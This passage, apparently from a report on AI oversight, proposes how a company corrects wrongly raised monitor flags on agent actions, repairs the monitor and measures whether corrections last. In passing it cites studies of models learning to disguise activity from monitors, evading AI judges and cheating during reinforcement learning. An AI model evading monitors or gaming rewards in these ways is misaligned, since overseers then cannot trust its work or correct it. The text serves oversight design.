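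A developer can also drop flagged responses instead of penalizing them. Dropping them stopped the model from learning to disguise its internal activity from monitors that read it, though the model still found other ways to cheat. It brought no benefit when the monitors were AI judges. Dropping a response should do less harm than penalizing it when the flag is a false positive, because the model only loses one good example.

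### What full correction requires

Suppose a reinvestigation finds that an upload flagged as a leak went to the company's own server. By then, the flag is in the monitor's log, the account record, a set of training labels and a monthly count of misbehavior. The correction steps below are proposals based partly on credit law and partly on the experiments.

The company first needs a record of who received the flag and what they did with it. Every flag should have an identifier that stays with each copy, so that a reviewer who sees three entries with the same identifier can count them once. *Auditable Belief Updates* similarly calls for tracking where agents' beliefs come from.

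The company should then correct every copy without waiting for the operator to ask. Credit law makes consumers name the recipients, but an operator usually can't know which systems inside an AI company have read a flag. What counts as correction depends on how the recipient used it:

- If a lead agent discarded the helper's work, the operator needs to know so that someone can restore it or repeat the task.
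- If the flag contributed to a limit on the account, someone should make that decision again without it.
- If it entered a published rate, the company should publish a dated revision. In Zhang's survey, for example, withdrawing 30 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion in the public collection would lower the rate from 1.9% to 1.3%.
- If a developer has not yet trained on the label, removing it is enough. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, repairing wrong rejections raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

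A trained model is harder to correct, because deleting the label doesn't reverse what the model learned from it. The developer can test whether the model now avoids uploads that it should make and, if so, train it further on corrected examples or restore a version from before the mistake. One wrong label among thousands will rarely justify this, but it might be justified if a faulty rule produced thousands of similar labels.

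The company should keep a record of each withdrawn flag, because it needs its old mistakes to measure false positives and test repairs. It can store the flag in a restricted archive, marked as withdrawn, where no system that makes decisions about users can read it.

A withdrawn flag could return when a company restores a backup, merges two databases or runs the same monitor over old transcripts. The company should reinstate the flag only if a person certifies that new evidence supports it, and should tell the operator within five business days, as credit bureaus must. Another run of the same monitor should not count as new evidence. This restriction should apply only to the flagged upload, so that later misbehavior on the account can still be flagged.

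The company should also look for other flags with the same cause, including undisputed ones. It could start with every flag that cites the same rule and server. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) offers a way to find related errors in the checkers used for training. If someone rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning, a checker that rejects the new version has made a mistake, and no person needs to judge the case. A company could test monitors the same way by changing the file's name or rewording a clear permission, then checking that the verdict stays the same.

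The reverse test helps a company repair the monitor without causing it to miss real misbehavior. The monitor should flag the upload if the destination is changed to an unknown server or the permission is removed. A repair that allows every upload to the company's server would pass the first test but might let an agent upload a colleague's passwords there. A narrower repair would allow this project's files and still block secrets. The company should rerun both tests whenever it changes the monitor.

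Overcorrecting a monitor can also affect other models. If a repair makes the monitor miss cheating, transcripts of that cheating may end up in another model's training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 1.2% of the training transcripts contained cheating, yet two of the six models trained on them soon began to cheat during reinforcement learning. Keeping only the transcripts whose work was actually correct removed the effect.

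Replacing the monitor may not solve the problem either. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a model that had learned to evade one AI judge also lowered the accuracy of three others by 30% to 34%, although it had never trained against them. The company should therefore test a repaired monitor on its current agents' work as well as on the old cases that revealed the fault.

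### Measuring whether corrections last

A company could overturn every wrong flag that operators dispute and still leave copies in use. Three measures would show this:

- **Time to correction** runs from the decision to withdraw a flag until the company has corrected its last known copy. The company should also report the time since the flag was raised, because the operator bears the consequences for that whole period.
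- **Share of copies corrected** is the proportion of known copies that the company corrects within a set time, such as a week.
- **Rate of return** is the share of withdrawn flags that reappear within, say, 90 days without new evidence.

A company can correct most copies of its withdrawn flags and still leave many of those flags only partly corrected. Suppose it withdraws 200 flags that have 1,000 known copies in total, and corrects 940 of the copies, or 94%, within a week. If the remaining 60 copies belong to 60 different flags, the company has fully corrected only 70% of the flags. It should publish both percentages. If 8 of the 200 flags reappear, the rate of return is 4%.

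A low rate of return could also mean that the monitor now flags very little, so the company should publish that rate alongside the share of planted misbehavior cases the monitor catches.

None of these measures covers copies the company doesn't know about. To look for them, it could raise a false flag with a unique identifier on a test account, let it spread through the usual systems and then withdraw it. A week later, staff would search every log, account record, training set and report for the identifier. Any copy outside the restricted archive would reveal a route the correction process had missed.
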